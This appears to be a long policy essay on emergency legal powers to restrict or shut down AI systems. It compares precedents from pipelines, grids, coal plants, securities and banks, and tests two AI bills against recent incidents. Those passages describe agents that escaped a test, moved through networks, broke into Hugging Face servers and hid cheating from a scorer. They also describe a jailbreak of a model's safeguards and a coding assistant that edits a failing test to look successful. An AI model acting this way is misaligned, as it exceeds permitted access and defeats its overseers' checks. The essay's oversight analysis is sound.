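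The TSA issued both directives without public comment, under 49 U.S.C. 114(l)(2), which applies when the agency's Administrator determines that a directive "must be issued immediately in order to protect transportation security". Such a directive expires after 90 days unless the Transportation Security Oversight Board ratifies it, in which case it can last up to a year. The board has members from seven parts of the executive branch, including the Defense and Justice Departments.

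In October 2022 the TSA used the same power to make railroads separate their networks, monitor them continuously and install security updates promptly. It has reissued the directive every year since. Two freight railroads that operate as CN sued, arguing that an emergency is a sudden and definite event, such as a fire or flood, and that a threat lasting for years cannot be one. A federal appeals court in Chicago, the Seventh Circuit, rejected that argument in *Grand Trunk Corporation v. TSA* (2025). Judge Thomas Kirsch started from the statute, under which the test is whether the TSA has determined that it must act immediately, though he conceded that CN's definition had "intuitive appeal". He deferred to the agency on national security and pointed out that it had updated each directive using new intelligence.

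Some of the court's other reasons are weaker. Kirsch observed that six national emergencies had lasted more than 25 years, but Congress was trying to prevent emergencies of that length when it passed IEEPA. He also relied on the oversight board's approval, but the public record did not show that the board had ratified the latest directive, whose first 90 days had ended almost three weeks before the ruling. The court presumed that the board had done so, because neither side had said otherwise and the board had once published a ratification six months late.

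The day after the Seventh Circuit ruled, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against the TSA in *City of Billings v. TSA* (2025). It threw out a requirement that major airports physically screen their workers because the TSA had skipped public notice and comment, as Cozen O'Connor's *Behind Closed Doors No More* (2025) explains. The agency had used its ordinary process for amending airport security programs, so it could not rely on an emergency to justify skipping that step. But the same court upheld an emergency amendment requiring cybersecurity measures at airports, according to Mealey's *D.C. Circuit Panel Denies Airport Board Challenge To Cybersecurity Amendment* (2026).

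An AI statute could create a similar oversight board, since officials from other departments may notice that an order is mistaken or too broad. Ratification would be a stronger check if the board had to publish its vote within days and if its chair were someone other than the Secretary of Homeland Security, who oversees the TSA.

A drafter should be more careful with the holding in *Grand Trunk*. The rail directives added precautions while the trains kept running, so renewing them for another year cost the industry money but did not shut it down. A shutdown order against an AI system, renewed for three years, would destroy the product. The court also thought that directives were probably the wrong way to impose elaborate compliance programs permanently. The TSA proposed an ordinary rule in November 2024, but it took no further step between the close of comments in February 2025 and the ruling.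 An agency that can renew an emergency directive every year has little reason to finish the rule that would replace it.

### Fifteen-day orders for the power grid

Congress set tighter limits for the power grid in December 2015, when it added section 215A to the Federal Power Act. The section defines a grid security emergency as an actual or imminent disruption of the grid by a cyberattack, an electromagnetic pulse, a solar storm or a physical attack. The President must first identify the emergency in writing. The Secretary of Energy can then order any owner, user or operator of critical electric infrastructure to take whatever measures the Secretary judges necessary, "with or without notice, hearing, or report". The President must promptly explain the decision to the responsible committees of Congress.

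Each order expires within 15 days. The Secretary can reissue it only if the President states in writing each time that the emergency continues or that the measure is still required. A company can ask the Secretary to reconsider, or petition at any time for the order to end by showing that the emergency is over and that the company has taken the required steps. But the Secretary has "sole discretion" over whether to stay the order in the meantime, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Internal Procedures for Issuance of a Grid Security Emergency Order* (2018).

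There is no public record of a President declaring a grid security emergency, so these limits are untested. One provision worth copying requires the government, where practicable, to give key staff at the company temporary access to the classified information behind the order. A similar duty in June would have let Anthropic's engineers check the evidence of the jailbreak at once.

Section 215A also requires the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to set up a way for companies to recover substantial costs of obeying an order, if they spent the money prudently and cannot reasonably recover it through their prices. When an order protects a military base's power supply, the base pays. If obeying an order causes a company to break other rules under the Federal Power Act, that is not a violation unless the company was grossly negligent. An AI statute would need broader protection from liability,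 because a developer that switches off a model may breach contracts with its customers.

If an AI system were attacking the grid, section 215A might already allow a crude shutdown. The Secretary could order a utility to disconnect the data center running the system, on the ground that this was necessary to protect the grid. But the statute requires a "malicious act", and a developer whose agent broke into a control system during a test would say that nobody had acted maliciously. An AI statute should avoid conditions that depend on motive.

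### The coal plant that cannot close

The Secretary has an older power with looser limits. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, enacted in 1935, lets the Secretary order power plants to run, without a presidential declaration, during a war or when "an emergency exists" because of a shortage of electricity or other causes. An order that may conflict with environmental law expires after 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it for 90 days at a time, and the statute does not limit the number of renewals. The Department of Energy's *Grid Security Emergency Orders* (2018) confirms that section 215A supplements the Secretary's existing authority, so its stricter limits did not narrow section 202(c).

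The older power caused few problems for most of its history. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* cites a count of 29 uses before 2000, 22 of them related to the Second World War. Some later orders lasted only a few hours, including one for a 2023 heat wave in Texas.

In 2025 the Department of Energy began using its emergency power to keep coal plants from closing. Consumers Energy planned to retire its J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan on 31 May 2025. State regulators and the regional grid operator had approved the closure after finding that the company had enough replacement power. On 23 May Energy Secretary Chris Wright declared an emergency in parts of the Midwest and ordered the plant to stay available for 90 days. He has renewed the order six times. He issued the latest renewal on 13 November 2026 (Walton, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan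 coal plant online*, 2026). It runs until 12 February 2027, 630 days after the first order (The Vanguard USA, *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027*, 2026).

The Campbell orders make a plant run, whereas an AI order would make a system stop, but the time limit would have the same weakness, because the official who declared the emergency also decides whether it continues. In November, Wright's department said the conditions behind the first order persisted, citing a report on the previous winter's storms.

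Court review came too late to affect any single order. Anyone who objects to a 202(c) order must ask the Department of Energy to reconsider it before going to court. The department's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2025) answered objections to the first order on 8 September 2025, more than two weeks after that order expired. Michigan's Attorney General (2025) then asked the department to reconsider and stay the second order. That order expired on 19 November, and the department replied on 21 January in an order with the same title (2026).

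Michigan, two other states and several environmental groups had meanwhile challenged the first order in court. At the hearing in May 2026, Judge Cornelia Pillard asked what stopped the power from being "carte blanche" for the Secretary. The government's lawyer answered that each order needed substantial evidence, but called the question difficult "because the statute is open-ended", Utility Dive reported.

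On 11 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit set the first order aside in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). Writing for a unanimous panel, Pillard held that section 202(c) requires a risk of substantial harm from inadequate supply that calls for immediate action by the department rather than the states. Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE's Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026) reports that one of the two documents the department relied on had found adequate resources for peak demand, and the other had found sufficient capacity in every zone. The court faulted the department for not specifying how severe a shortfall might be, when and where it might happen, or how likely it was. Those four details would be a sensible minimum for a finding about an AI system too, although likelihood would be hard to estimate.

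The department has some reason to act before a shortage is certain, because a closed power plant is hard to bring back once its owner has let the staff go and dismantled the equipment. Wright says that keeping plants like Campbell available has prevented blackouts and probably saved lives. West Virginia and 12 other states supported the department when it asked the court to reconsider. But the department had predicted that the emergency conditions were likely to continue in later years, and Congress left that kind of long-term planning to the states. By the same reasoning, an official who believes that frontier models will be dangerous for years should ask Congress for a permanent rule.

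*DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that the court refused on 4 December to reconsider its ruling. The government has until early March to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. The plant remains under the seventh order for now because the ruling set aside only the first, which had expired more than a year earlier. Challenges to later orders were still pending when the court ruled. Benesch counts more than 40 such orders and extensions nationwide since May 2025. Grist's *A federal judge just told Trump there's no 'emergency'* (2026) reports that several lawsuits over other plants had been on hold awaiting the Campbell decision.

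### Who pays, and who objects

By the end of June 2026, the Campbell orders had cost $259 million, after subtracting the $239 million the plant earned from selling power. By November, Consumers Energy put its spending at more than $300 million. It wants to recover the money from customers in Michigan and ten other states, and FERC has not yet settled the matter. On 1 October, FERC rejected a plan to recover the costs of a Washington State plant under a similar order.

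Cost recovery also affected who went to court. Consumers Energy, the company under the order, had little reason to fight it and joined the Michigan case on the government's side to protect its claim to repayment. States and environmental groups brought the challenge. An AI statute that promised developers compensation could likewise give them little reason to sue, so it should also let customers sue, as Legion LegalTech tried to do in June.

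Compensation is harder to justify for a dangerous model than for a power plant that the government wants to keep running. Congress once required the Environmental Protection Agency to pay the owners of pesticides it had suspended. It changed the system in 1988 after critics complained that the payments discouraged the agency from acting. A drafter could instead let a developer recover its costs only if a court or review board finds that the government had no adequate basis for the order. Officials would then have a reason to check their evidence, and a developer whose model was dangerous would bear the losses.

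### Ten-day trading suspensions

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also tried renewing a short order repeatedly, and the Supreme Court stopped the practice. The SEC can suspend trading in a company's shares without notice or a hearing. The limit was ten days in the 1970s and is now ten business days, under 15 U.S.C. 78l(k). In November 1973 the SEC suspended trading in Canadian Javelin, whose press releases it suspected were misleading, and kept reissuing the order until January 1975. It began a second series of orders that April and continued it for about a year.

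Samuel Sloan, an investor who owned 13 shares, challenged the practice and argued the case himself. In *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) all nine Justices agreed that the SEC could not issue consecutive suspensions based on a single set of circumstances. The statute allowed a suspension of up to ten days. Another provision allowed one of up to a year, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, which the SEC could have avoided indefinitely by renewing the shorter suspensions. The government objected that some dangers last longer than ten days. The Court accepted that this might be true but left it to Congress to authorize longer suspensions. The orders had expired by then, but the Court refused to dismiss the case as moot, for the same reason that the appeals court later gave in the DC-10 case.

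*Sloan* does not settle the Campbell dispute, because section 202(c) expressly allows renewals and the SEC's statute did not. A drafter who wants the rule in *Sloan* has to write it into the statute. Even then, barring renewal "on the same facts" leaves a large loophole. The TSA cited new intelligence every year, and the Department of Energy cited a new winter storm. An official who has to describe something new about an AI model every two weeks can usually do so, because researchers keep finding new jailbreaks.

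A fixed limit on total duration is harder to get around. Congress set one for the SEC's separate power to issue market-wide emergency orders, which the SEC can extend to at most 30 calendar days in total. In September 2008, during the financial crisis, the SEC used that power to ban short selling, or betting that a share price will fall, in roughly 800 financial companies. The ban ended on 8 October, after less than three weeks and within the limit. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, later said that its costs appeared to outweigh its benefits.

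The drawback is that the emergency order expires after thirty days even if the danger is real and nobody has fixed it. A fixed limit on the order's total length works only if the agency has a slower, fuller procedure that can take over before then.

### Temporary orders against banks

Bank regulators have that combination. Under 12 U.S.C. 1818, a regulator that finds a bank breaking the law or running itself unsafely serves it with a notice of charges, normally followed by a hearing 30 to 60 days later. If the practice is likely to make the bank insolvent, drain its assets or otherwise harm depositors before that case is over, subsection (c) lets the regulator issue a temporary cease-and-desist order that takes effect as soon as the bank receives it. The regulator cannot issue one without bringing charges, so each emergency order comes with a process that should end in a reasoned decision.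 The FRONTIER Act would also pair a short order with a longer one that requires a full finding.

The bank has ten days to ask a federal district court to set the order aside, limit it or suspend it. If it misses that deadline, it has little recourse until the regulator's own case ends, because the section bars courts from interfering in any other way. An AI statute could let objectors go quickly to a trial judge, who can hear witnesses, instead of making them go through the department before they can reach an appeals court, as the Campbell procedure did. Banks have lawyers who know the system, but a ten-day deadline would be hard on a startup that depends on somebody else's model and learns of the order from the news.

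Subsection (c) also lets the regulator issue a temporary order solely because a bank's records are so incomplete that the regulator cannot determine its financial condition. The order can require the bank to restore the records or stop the activity that caused the problem. An AI developer that could not produce logs of what its agents had done could face a similar order, limited to those agents, until it could account for their actions.

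Temporary orders under banking law have two drawbacks. They last until the regulator's case ends, so a slow regulator benefits from its own delay. They can also push the target to settle before a judge reviews the dispute. In March 1992 the federal savings and loan regulator charged Kaye Scholer, a New York law firm, over its work for a failed savings institution, and demanded $275 million. It also issued a temporary order restricting what the firm and its partners could do with their assets. The firm settled for $41 million within a week, before its ten days to challenge the order in court had run out. It may have been liable for that much anyway, but no court decided the question. Anthropic negotiated under similar pressure in June, which is a reason to forbid an agency from using an emergency order to extract unrelated promises.

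| Power | How long an order lasts | What it takes to continue | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSA security directive | 90 days | Ratification by the oversight board, for up to a year, then a new directive | The pipeline or railroad |
| Grid security order, section 215A | 15 days | A new written statement by the President every 15 days | Electricity customers if FERC allows it; the base, for military supplies |
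| Power plant order, section 202(c) | 90 days if it may conflict with environmental law | The Secretary's decision, with no limit on renewals | In dispute at FERC |
| SEC trading suspension | 10 business days | A hearing, or new circumstances | The company and its investors |
| SEC market-wide order | 10 business days | A finding that the emergency persists; never more than 30 calendar days in all | Investors |
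| Temporary order against a bank | Until the regulator's case ends | Nothing further | The bank |

### Keeping the service running

When a bank fails, regulators try to close it without cutting off its customers. The federal or state authority that chartered the bank shuts it, often on a Friday, and appoints the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) as receiver. The FDIC takes control of the bank, pays insured depositors and sells what it can, usually to another bank that reopens the branches on Monday.

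Silicon Valley Bank is the best-known recent example. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and California closed the bank the next morning. Most of its deposits were above the insurance limit, so many technology companies did not know whether they could pay their staff. On Sunday the government guaranteed every deposit. On Monday the FDIC opened a temporary "bridge bank", which it sold to First Citizens two weeks later. Customers kept their accounts. The FDIC first estimated the cost to its insurance fund at $20 billion.

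A government receiver would be a poor choice for an AI company. The FDIC has specialist staff, an insurance fund and decades of practice, while no federal agency could take over a frontier model and run it safely after a single weekend. The useful precedent is the bridge bank, and for a hosted model the natural equivalent is an earlier version that customers already know and that lacks the dangerous ability. Anthropic's older models stayed available in June, but a company that had built its software around Fable 5 still had to find out whether one of them could do the same work.

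An AI statute could therefore require developers that serve hospitals, utilities and other critical infrastructure to keep a fallback version ready and to file a plan for switching customers to it. Large banks already have to file plans showing how the FDIC could wind them down. Infrastructure operators should also have a duty to prepare to work without AI, because the fallback version may share the flaw that prompted the order, or the danger may lie in the developer's own security. A hospital, for example, should have practiced running its appointments for a few days without any AI model. Colonial stopped its pipeline partly because it could not tell how far the attackers had got, and such a stop is less risky for an operator with a tested fallback.

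## Choosing the trigger and the official who decides

Officials with emergency power over AI can mistakenly stop a system that would have done no serious harm or leave a dangerous one running. The wording of the trigger largely determines which mistake is more common. That wording matters more for AI than for aircraft or reactors, because AI developers hold no federal license that officials could suspend based only on doubts about safety.

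### Four kinds of trigger

A law that lets officials act only after harm has occurred produces few false alarms, because the harm is evident and the dispute is mostly about its cause. But an order to stop or restrict the system comes too late for the first victims, and a hosted model can fail for all its customers in the same hour. Adding up the damage may also take weeks, so a trigger set at a dollar amount can leave officials waiting while losses grow.

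Misbehavior by the system is an earlier sign of danger. A statute can list acts such as hiding activity from a monitor or ignoring an instruction to stop, and engineers can often prove from logs that one took place. But mild versions are common. A coding assistant that quietly edits a failing test so that its program appears to work has hidden a failure from a check, yet nobody would shut down a national service over it. Such a list also misses a model that does exactly what a criminal asks.

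If the law lets officials act on predicted harm, they can stop either sort of model before anyone is hurt, but they have to rely on a forecast. Nobody has reliable estimates of how often AI systems fail, so two honest officials could read the same test results and disagree widely. A determined official can also stretch a forecast, as the Energy Department did when it kept the Campbell coal plant open.

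A statute can instead base its trigger on capability, meaning what a model can do in tests, such as breaking into a simulated company network without help. Testers can measure this before release. But the skill a model uses to attack software also helps defenders find flaws, and a trigger based purely on capability would treat a well-guarded model the same as an unguarded one. It would also become outdated quickly, since other models soon catch up. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act uses an even rougher measure, the amount of computing used in training, so it would stop harmless large systems and miss small dangerous ones.

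How much certainty to demand depends on what the order costs. If a harm H has probability p, an order that would prevent it at cost C is worth issuing when p × H is greater than C. Suppose an attack would do $1 billion of damage. If blocking one ability for a week costs customers $50 million, the order is justified when the chance of the attack exceeds 5%. If a full shutdown costs $500 million, the chance has to exceed 50%. Officials will rarely know these figures well, but the example shows why a small restriction and a total shutdown should have different triggers.

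### The AI Kill Switch Act: an incident that has occurred

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security can issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident has occurred". The bill counts four things as covered incidents, provided they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing":

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
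- conduct by the system that a developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damages
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario"

In a loss-of-control scenario, the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill gives four examples. The system might disobey instructions in a high-stakes setting, such as one involving critical infrastructure, change its operating rules or safety restrictions without permission, subvert a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, or gain unauthorized access to its own weights. Red-teaming means adversarial testing, in a controlled environment that simulates real conditions, to find a system's flaws.

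Only the item about deaths and damage requires any harm. The Secretary can therefore issue an order before harm occurs, but only after a system has misbehaved in a way that counts as a covered incident. The Secretary cannot issue one merely because a system is dangerous. The bill's sponsors describe it more broadly, referring to systems that "can cause" catastrophic harm in the press release from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill mentions risk only in the duties it places on companies. For example, a company must be able to suspend an account that it or the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident.

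The trigger for misbehaving systems is too loose because the definition of a loss-of-control scenario sets no minimum severity. Its four examples follow the word "including", so they do not limit it, and the coding assistant that edited its test would arguably qualify. A separate rule that any order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident would protect a company from an absurd shutdown, but the same definition also determines which incidents a company must report within 15 days. Companies would either send the agency many trivial reports or decide for themselves what to leave out. Requiring that the behavior could have caused serious harm if it had continued would help with both problems.

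### The FRONTIER Act: an imminent catastrophic risk

The FRONTIER Act depends on a prediction. The Secretary of Commerce can restrict a frontier model on finding that its development, deployment or internal use "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The harm must come about in one of three ways:

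- The model gives help that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- The model, with no meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than this general kind of AI model. It also excludes lawful federal activity, and harm from the model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

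The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending", and it applies the word to the risk rather than the harm. Read literally, this definition covers a model that might help someone build a weapon in three years, because the risk is present today. A court would probably read the word more strictly, as the D.C. Circuit did with "emergency" in the Campbell case, but a drafter should not rely on that. The workplace safety statute has better wording, because its test is whether the danger could kill someone before normal enforcement would remove it.

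The bill's threshold for harm, by contrast, may be too high for ordinary crime. If a thousand criminals used the same flaw in a model to extort $5 million each from different companies, the total would be $5 billion, but no single incident would come near the $1 billion threshold. Because the dollar threshold covers only property, it may also exclude much of what an outage costs, such as lost sales and overtime, which "economic damages" in the AI Kill Switch Act would probably include. The definition of catastrophic risk covers the storage of a model, but the emergency power does not mention storage. If spies were about to steal a developer's weights, the Secretary could restrict the model's use but might not be able to order the company to secure them.

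### The Hugging Face incident under both bills

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, OpenAI's lawyers would first dispute coverage, because the company had never offered its research model to third parties. Homeland Security could reply that OpenAI is a covered company, because it earned far more than $500 million in 2025 from the models it does sell, and that an incident involving any of its expensive models counts. The third-party condition is in the definition of a covered company, whereas a covered technology is any AI system that cost enough to develop. But the definition of a covered company refers throughout to "such technology", which suggests that the system sold and the system at fault must be the same. On that reading, GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, would not count either, because it was too new to have earned anything in 2025.

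The next obstacle would be the bill's exclusion for testing. OpenAI says the incident occurred during an internal evaluation. The break-in was not red-teaming as the bill defines it, because Hugging Face's production servers were not a "controlled environment". But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, and the agents were still trying to pass a test when they broke in. A court might well decide that a test stops being structured once it involves attacking a third party's computers, but OpenAI would have a reasonable argument that the exclusion applies.

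The exclusion would do more damage at an earlier stage. On 27 June, two weeks before the agents were running commands at Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its own network. Axios reports that staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided the evaluation did not need to stop. This was the best warning anyone had, and the bill would probably have excluded it because it arose within a test. Such warnings may become more common, as Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their testing environments.

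Testing does need some protection, because a company that deliberately provokes a model into hiding its work should not risk a shutdown for finding the flaw. The FRONTIER Act handles this better in its list of reportable incidents, which excludes deception by a model only within an evaluation "designed to elicit such behavior". OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking but not an escape.

If OpenAI got past neither obstacle, Homeland Security would still need one of the four kinds of incident. Nobody died, and no published figure suggests losses near $100 million. OpenAI ended the runs once it decided to, so the sabotage clause does not fit either. Concealment is arguable. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents tried to hide their cheating from an automated scorer but rarely seemed to aim at deceiving people.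 The clause does not require deceiving a person, so the question would be whether a scorer is a "monitoring mechanism".

Whether the loss-of-control clause applies depends on the system's goal. OpenAI had told the models to solve the benchmark, and it describes them as "hyperfocused" on doing so. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the same point in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), describing a system that "was directed to do something, and then did it". Homeland Security would argue that getting around the block on internet access was an unauthorized change to a safety restriction, which the bill lists as an example of loss of control. The department would probably win, but the bill should cover unauthorized means as well as unintended goals.

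The FRONTIER Act would avoid most of these disputes. It covers internal use and has no general exclusion for testing, and the break-in was both an unsupervised cyberattack and an evasion of the developer's control. Commerce would have more difficulty with the scale of harm, because the agents were trying to get test answers and did limited damage. It would have to argue that a model able to break into one company's servers unaided could next break into a hospital or a utility. While the agents were loose and nobody had identified their owner, that argument would have been strong enough for a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. It would have weakened quickly once OpenAI stopped the runs and deactivated the research model.

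### The Fable 5 bypass under both bills

The June order followed a reported bypass of the safeguards on Fable 5, not those on Mythos 5. The AI Kill Switch Act would almost certainly not have allowed the order. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to third parties, but the model was three days old and had no revenue from the previous year. More importantly, the model had answered a cleverly worded request. It had not resisted a shutdown, hidden anything or caused any damage. Homeland Security could argue that a model helping a hacker pursues a goal its developer did not intend, but that would be true whenever a user tricks a model into breaking a rule. The people who tricked this one were researchers looking for flaws, so the testing exclusion might also apply.

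The FRONTIER Act at least covers this kind of danger, because one of its three routes concerns help with weapons, including cyber weapons. The help must not be publicly available, and Anthropic says that other companies' public models could do the same things without any bypass. It is unclear whether that is a defense under the bill. The exclusion for public information does not count anything that people can get only from other AI models, presumably because two developers could otherwise each cite the other's model as a defense. The weapons route has no such limit, so an equally capable rival model might prevent a finding under it. If rivals' models count, a dangerous ability becomes lawful to sell as soon as two companies sell it, but if they do not, the Secretary can take one company's model offline while attackers switch to another. A drafter could say that rivals' models do not excuse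 a developer, but require the Secretary to explain why an order against only one developer would reduce the danger.

Commerce would also have had to show a material risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in losses from one incident. Anthropic says the technique exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that nobody had shown the company a bypass that led to a harmful result. The finding would have failed on the published evidence, though officials may have had more.

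Anthropic's broader objection was that such a standard would cause false alarms, halting almost every new release. Officials cannot use a trigger that every model meets to decide which one to stop. It would be harder to prove that a bypass gives attackers serious help they could not get otherwise, but that test would at least distinguish one model from another.

| Condition | Hugging Face incident | Fable 5 bypass |
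|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act: company and system covered | Doubtful; the main model was never on offer | Doubtful; on sale, but no revenue in 2025 |
| Outside structured testing | Disputed | Doubtful |
| Sabotage of a shutdown instruction | No | No |
| 10 deaths or $100 million in damage | No | No |
| Concealment from monitoring | Arguable | No |
| Loss of control | Probably | Unlikely |
| FRONTIER Act: company and system covered | Yes, above 10^26 operations | Yes, above 10^26 operations |
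| Help with a weapon that is not publicly available | No | Disputed |
| Unsupervised cyberattack or crime | Yes | No |
| Evading control | Yes | No |
| Present or impending risk on the required scale | Arguable until OpenAI stopped the runs | Weak on the published evidence |

### What the official must put in writing

Section 8(b) of the FRONTIER Act requires each finding to include a written statement of its factual basis and the Secretary's principal reasons. The order itself must describe "with reasonable particularity" the acts or circumstances that create the risk. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, which gave no explanation, would have failed both requirements.

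The bill also requires a technical assessment, but only if the Secretary has published methods relevant to the finding. Commerce must then apply those methods to the developer's activities before making the finding, and attach the result. In a published method, Commerce could specify which hacking tests it will run, with and without the model's safeguards, and how it will compare the results with what attackers can already do. This would give developers a standard to test against in advance, much as a license does in other industries. It might also have prevented the June order, since Anthropic says Commerce's own testers rated the old safeguards highly.

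Section 8 does not require the Secretary to publish any methods, and a Secretary who publishes none never has to prepare an assessment. The Secretary can also issue a provisional order without an assessment. That exception is sensible for an attack in progress, but Congress should require an assessment before any final order and set a deadline for publishing the first methods.

The FRONTIER Act also requires little detail in the order. It requires reasons but does not mention likelihood, one of the details the D.C. Circuit found missing in the Campbell case. It also does not require the order to state how much it would harm people who rely on the model, although the Act elsewhere tells auditors to weigh a model's benefits against its catastrophic risks. A rough range for each would be enough, as it was when Califano suspended phenformin.

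The AI Kill Switch Act requires less. The Secretary must report to Congress on the determination behind an order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require the Secretary to give the company reasons.

### Who should decide

Homeland Security has better connections to potential victims. CISA already works with the operators of power, water and communications systems and is used to issuing emergency directives. It has much less experience judging what an AI model can do. To make up for this, the AI Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before acting.

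The testing expertise is in the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. But the department's main job is to help American companies sell their products, and AI is now one of the most valuable of them. The Atomic Energy Commission similarly both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it up in 1974, largely because critics thought that promotion had weakened its safety work. A Commerce Secretary might hesitate to stop a leading exporter's model. The June episode also points to the opposite risk, that a Secretary with many dealings with a company will use a safety order to get unrelated concessions from it.

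The FRONTIER Act does little about either problem. The Secretary must consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security, but the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary and can act without their agreement. Requiring the head of the testing center to sign the technical assessment, and letting the Secretary overrule it only in writing, would help. A Secretary could still act on a hunch, but Congress and the courts would see that the testers had disagreed.

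An independent commission, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, decides by a vote of several members, who usually come from both parties. It can still act quickly, as the NRC did when it shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant a week after a tip. But commissions are now less independent. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against the legal protections that kept presidents from dismissing agency officials at will, so a president could probably remove commissioners who refused to issue or lift an order. A new commission would also take years to staff. Its remaining advantage is that several people would have to agree and record their reasons, whereas a Secretary could decide alone.

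The President can weigh military, diplomatic and economic effects together, and can settle disputes between departments. But requiring a presidential decision might mean the power is rarely used, as with the grid emergency law, which no President is known to have used. It would also increase suspicion that politics influenced the choice of target. Critics already raise this concern about the existing proposals. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* describes the Trump administration's control over when to use the switch as "the catch" in Lieu and Moran's bill. Giving the power to a different department would not remove that objection, because every Secretary serves the President.

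Anthropic's draft bill requires a court order, so officials with a weak case would lose before they did any harm. Judges regularly decide whether future harm is likely, and they can do so overnight. They are less suited to judging hacking tests that are a few hours old and that perhaps only the officials and the company understand. A judge is the best choice for a full shutdown based on a forecast, because the risk of error is greatest there and there is usually a day or two to spare. Officials need to act without a court order mainly when a system is already attacking someone.

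The official's rank also matters, as the contrast between the powers over drugs and mines suggests. The FRONTIER Act gives its power to the Secretary but, unlike the drug statute, does not expressly forbid delegation. A drafter could let the Under Secretary block a single account or ability and reserve larger orders for the Secretary.

### The objection that the power is too broad

Senator Rand Paul blocked Senator Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act in September because he considered its mandate open-ended. News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he thought it could affect search engines and medical software, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI instead. Kennedy refused because another study could delay action. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'* (2026) reports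 that Paul told reporters the next day it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry in one day on the Senate floor.

Kennedy answered that a kill switch is only an emergency shut-off, which the companies would control. The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy's Bill To Mandate AI 'Kill Switches'* adds that he called his bill imperfect but necessary. The House bills would let the government use the switch, so their sponsors cannot give the same answer. They argue instead that the thresholds confine the power to a few of the largest systems. Lieu also argues that the government needs clear authority because AI has moved from answering questions to taking actions.

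The thresholds resolve most of Paul's objection. But the AI Kill Switch Act also covers a company that operates a system containing someone else's large model, if it offers the system to others and earns $500 million a year from it. A doctor's office would be exempt, but a national prescription service built on a frontier model might not be, and a search engine with a built-in model could easily be covered. Such a company would need a way to switch the model off, which is a modest requirement if the rest of the service can run without it.

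Thierer's criticism is harder to answer. He thinks it "very unlikely" that officials could use such a power quickly enough to stop an intrusion, and more likely that they would misuse it. He is probably right about speed in a case like Hugging Face, where nobody knew whose agents were involved. He is less persuasive where the company is known and refuses to act. Thierer also warns that companies would do only what the government requires and stop competing on safety. That is a fair concern about the bill's standing duties, but it has little to do with an order that officials issue after something has gone wrong.

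Coverage can also change after a bill passes. According to his office, Rep. Ted Lieu said the bill as written would not affect open-weight models. That is right for a developer that only publishes its weights, though a cloud company that hosts an open model for customers could be covered if it earned enough. But Homeland Security must revisit the definitions every year, taking into account how developers make their weights available, so the department that issues the orders could also make more companies subject to them. The FRONTIER Act lets Commerce raise its thresholds but not lower them. That would better address Paul's concern, but Commerce could not act against a dangerous model trained with computing below the threshold until Congress changed the law.

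## Deciding what an order can require

If an official can only order a full shutdown, they have to choose between doing nothing and cutting off every customer. Whether milder measures are available depends on the statute, on which controls the company has already built, and on whether the company still controls every copy of the model.

### From one account to the whole model

The AI Kill Switch Act mentions seven measures that a company could take against a model it hosts.

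| Measure | What the company does | Danger it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account | Rejects requests that carry that customer's access key | One customer misusing the model | The customer can open another account or steal a key |
| Throttle use | Limits how many requests the servers answer, or how fast | Automated attacks that need thousands of attempts | A single harmful answer still gets through |
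| Cut computing power | Assigns fewer servers to the model | Large numbers of agents working at once | Slows harmless users too |
| Disable one capability | Removes a tool, or filters requests and answers | One dangerous skill, such as writing attack code | Filters miss some requests and block harmless ones |
| Fall back to an earlier version | Sends requests to an older model | A flaw that is new in the latest version | The older model may share the flaw or do the job badly |
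| Suspend the model | Stops all answers for a time | A danger that nobody can yet isolate | Every customer loses the service |
| Shut the model down | Ends the service | A model that nobody can control or repair | Every customer loses the service, perhaps for good |

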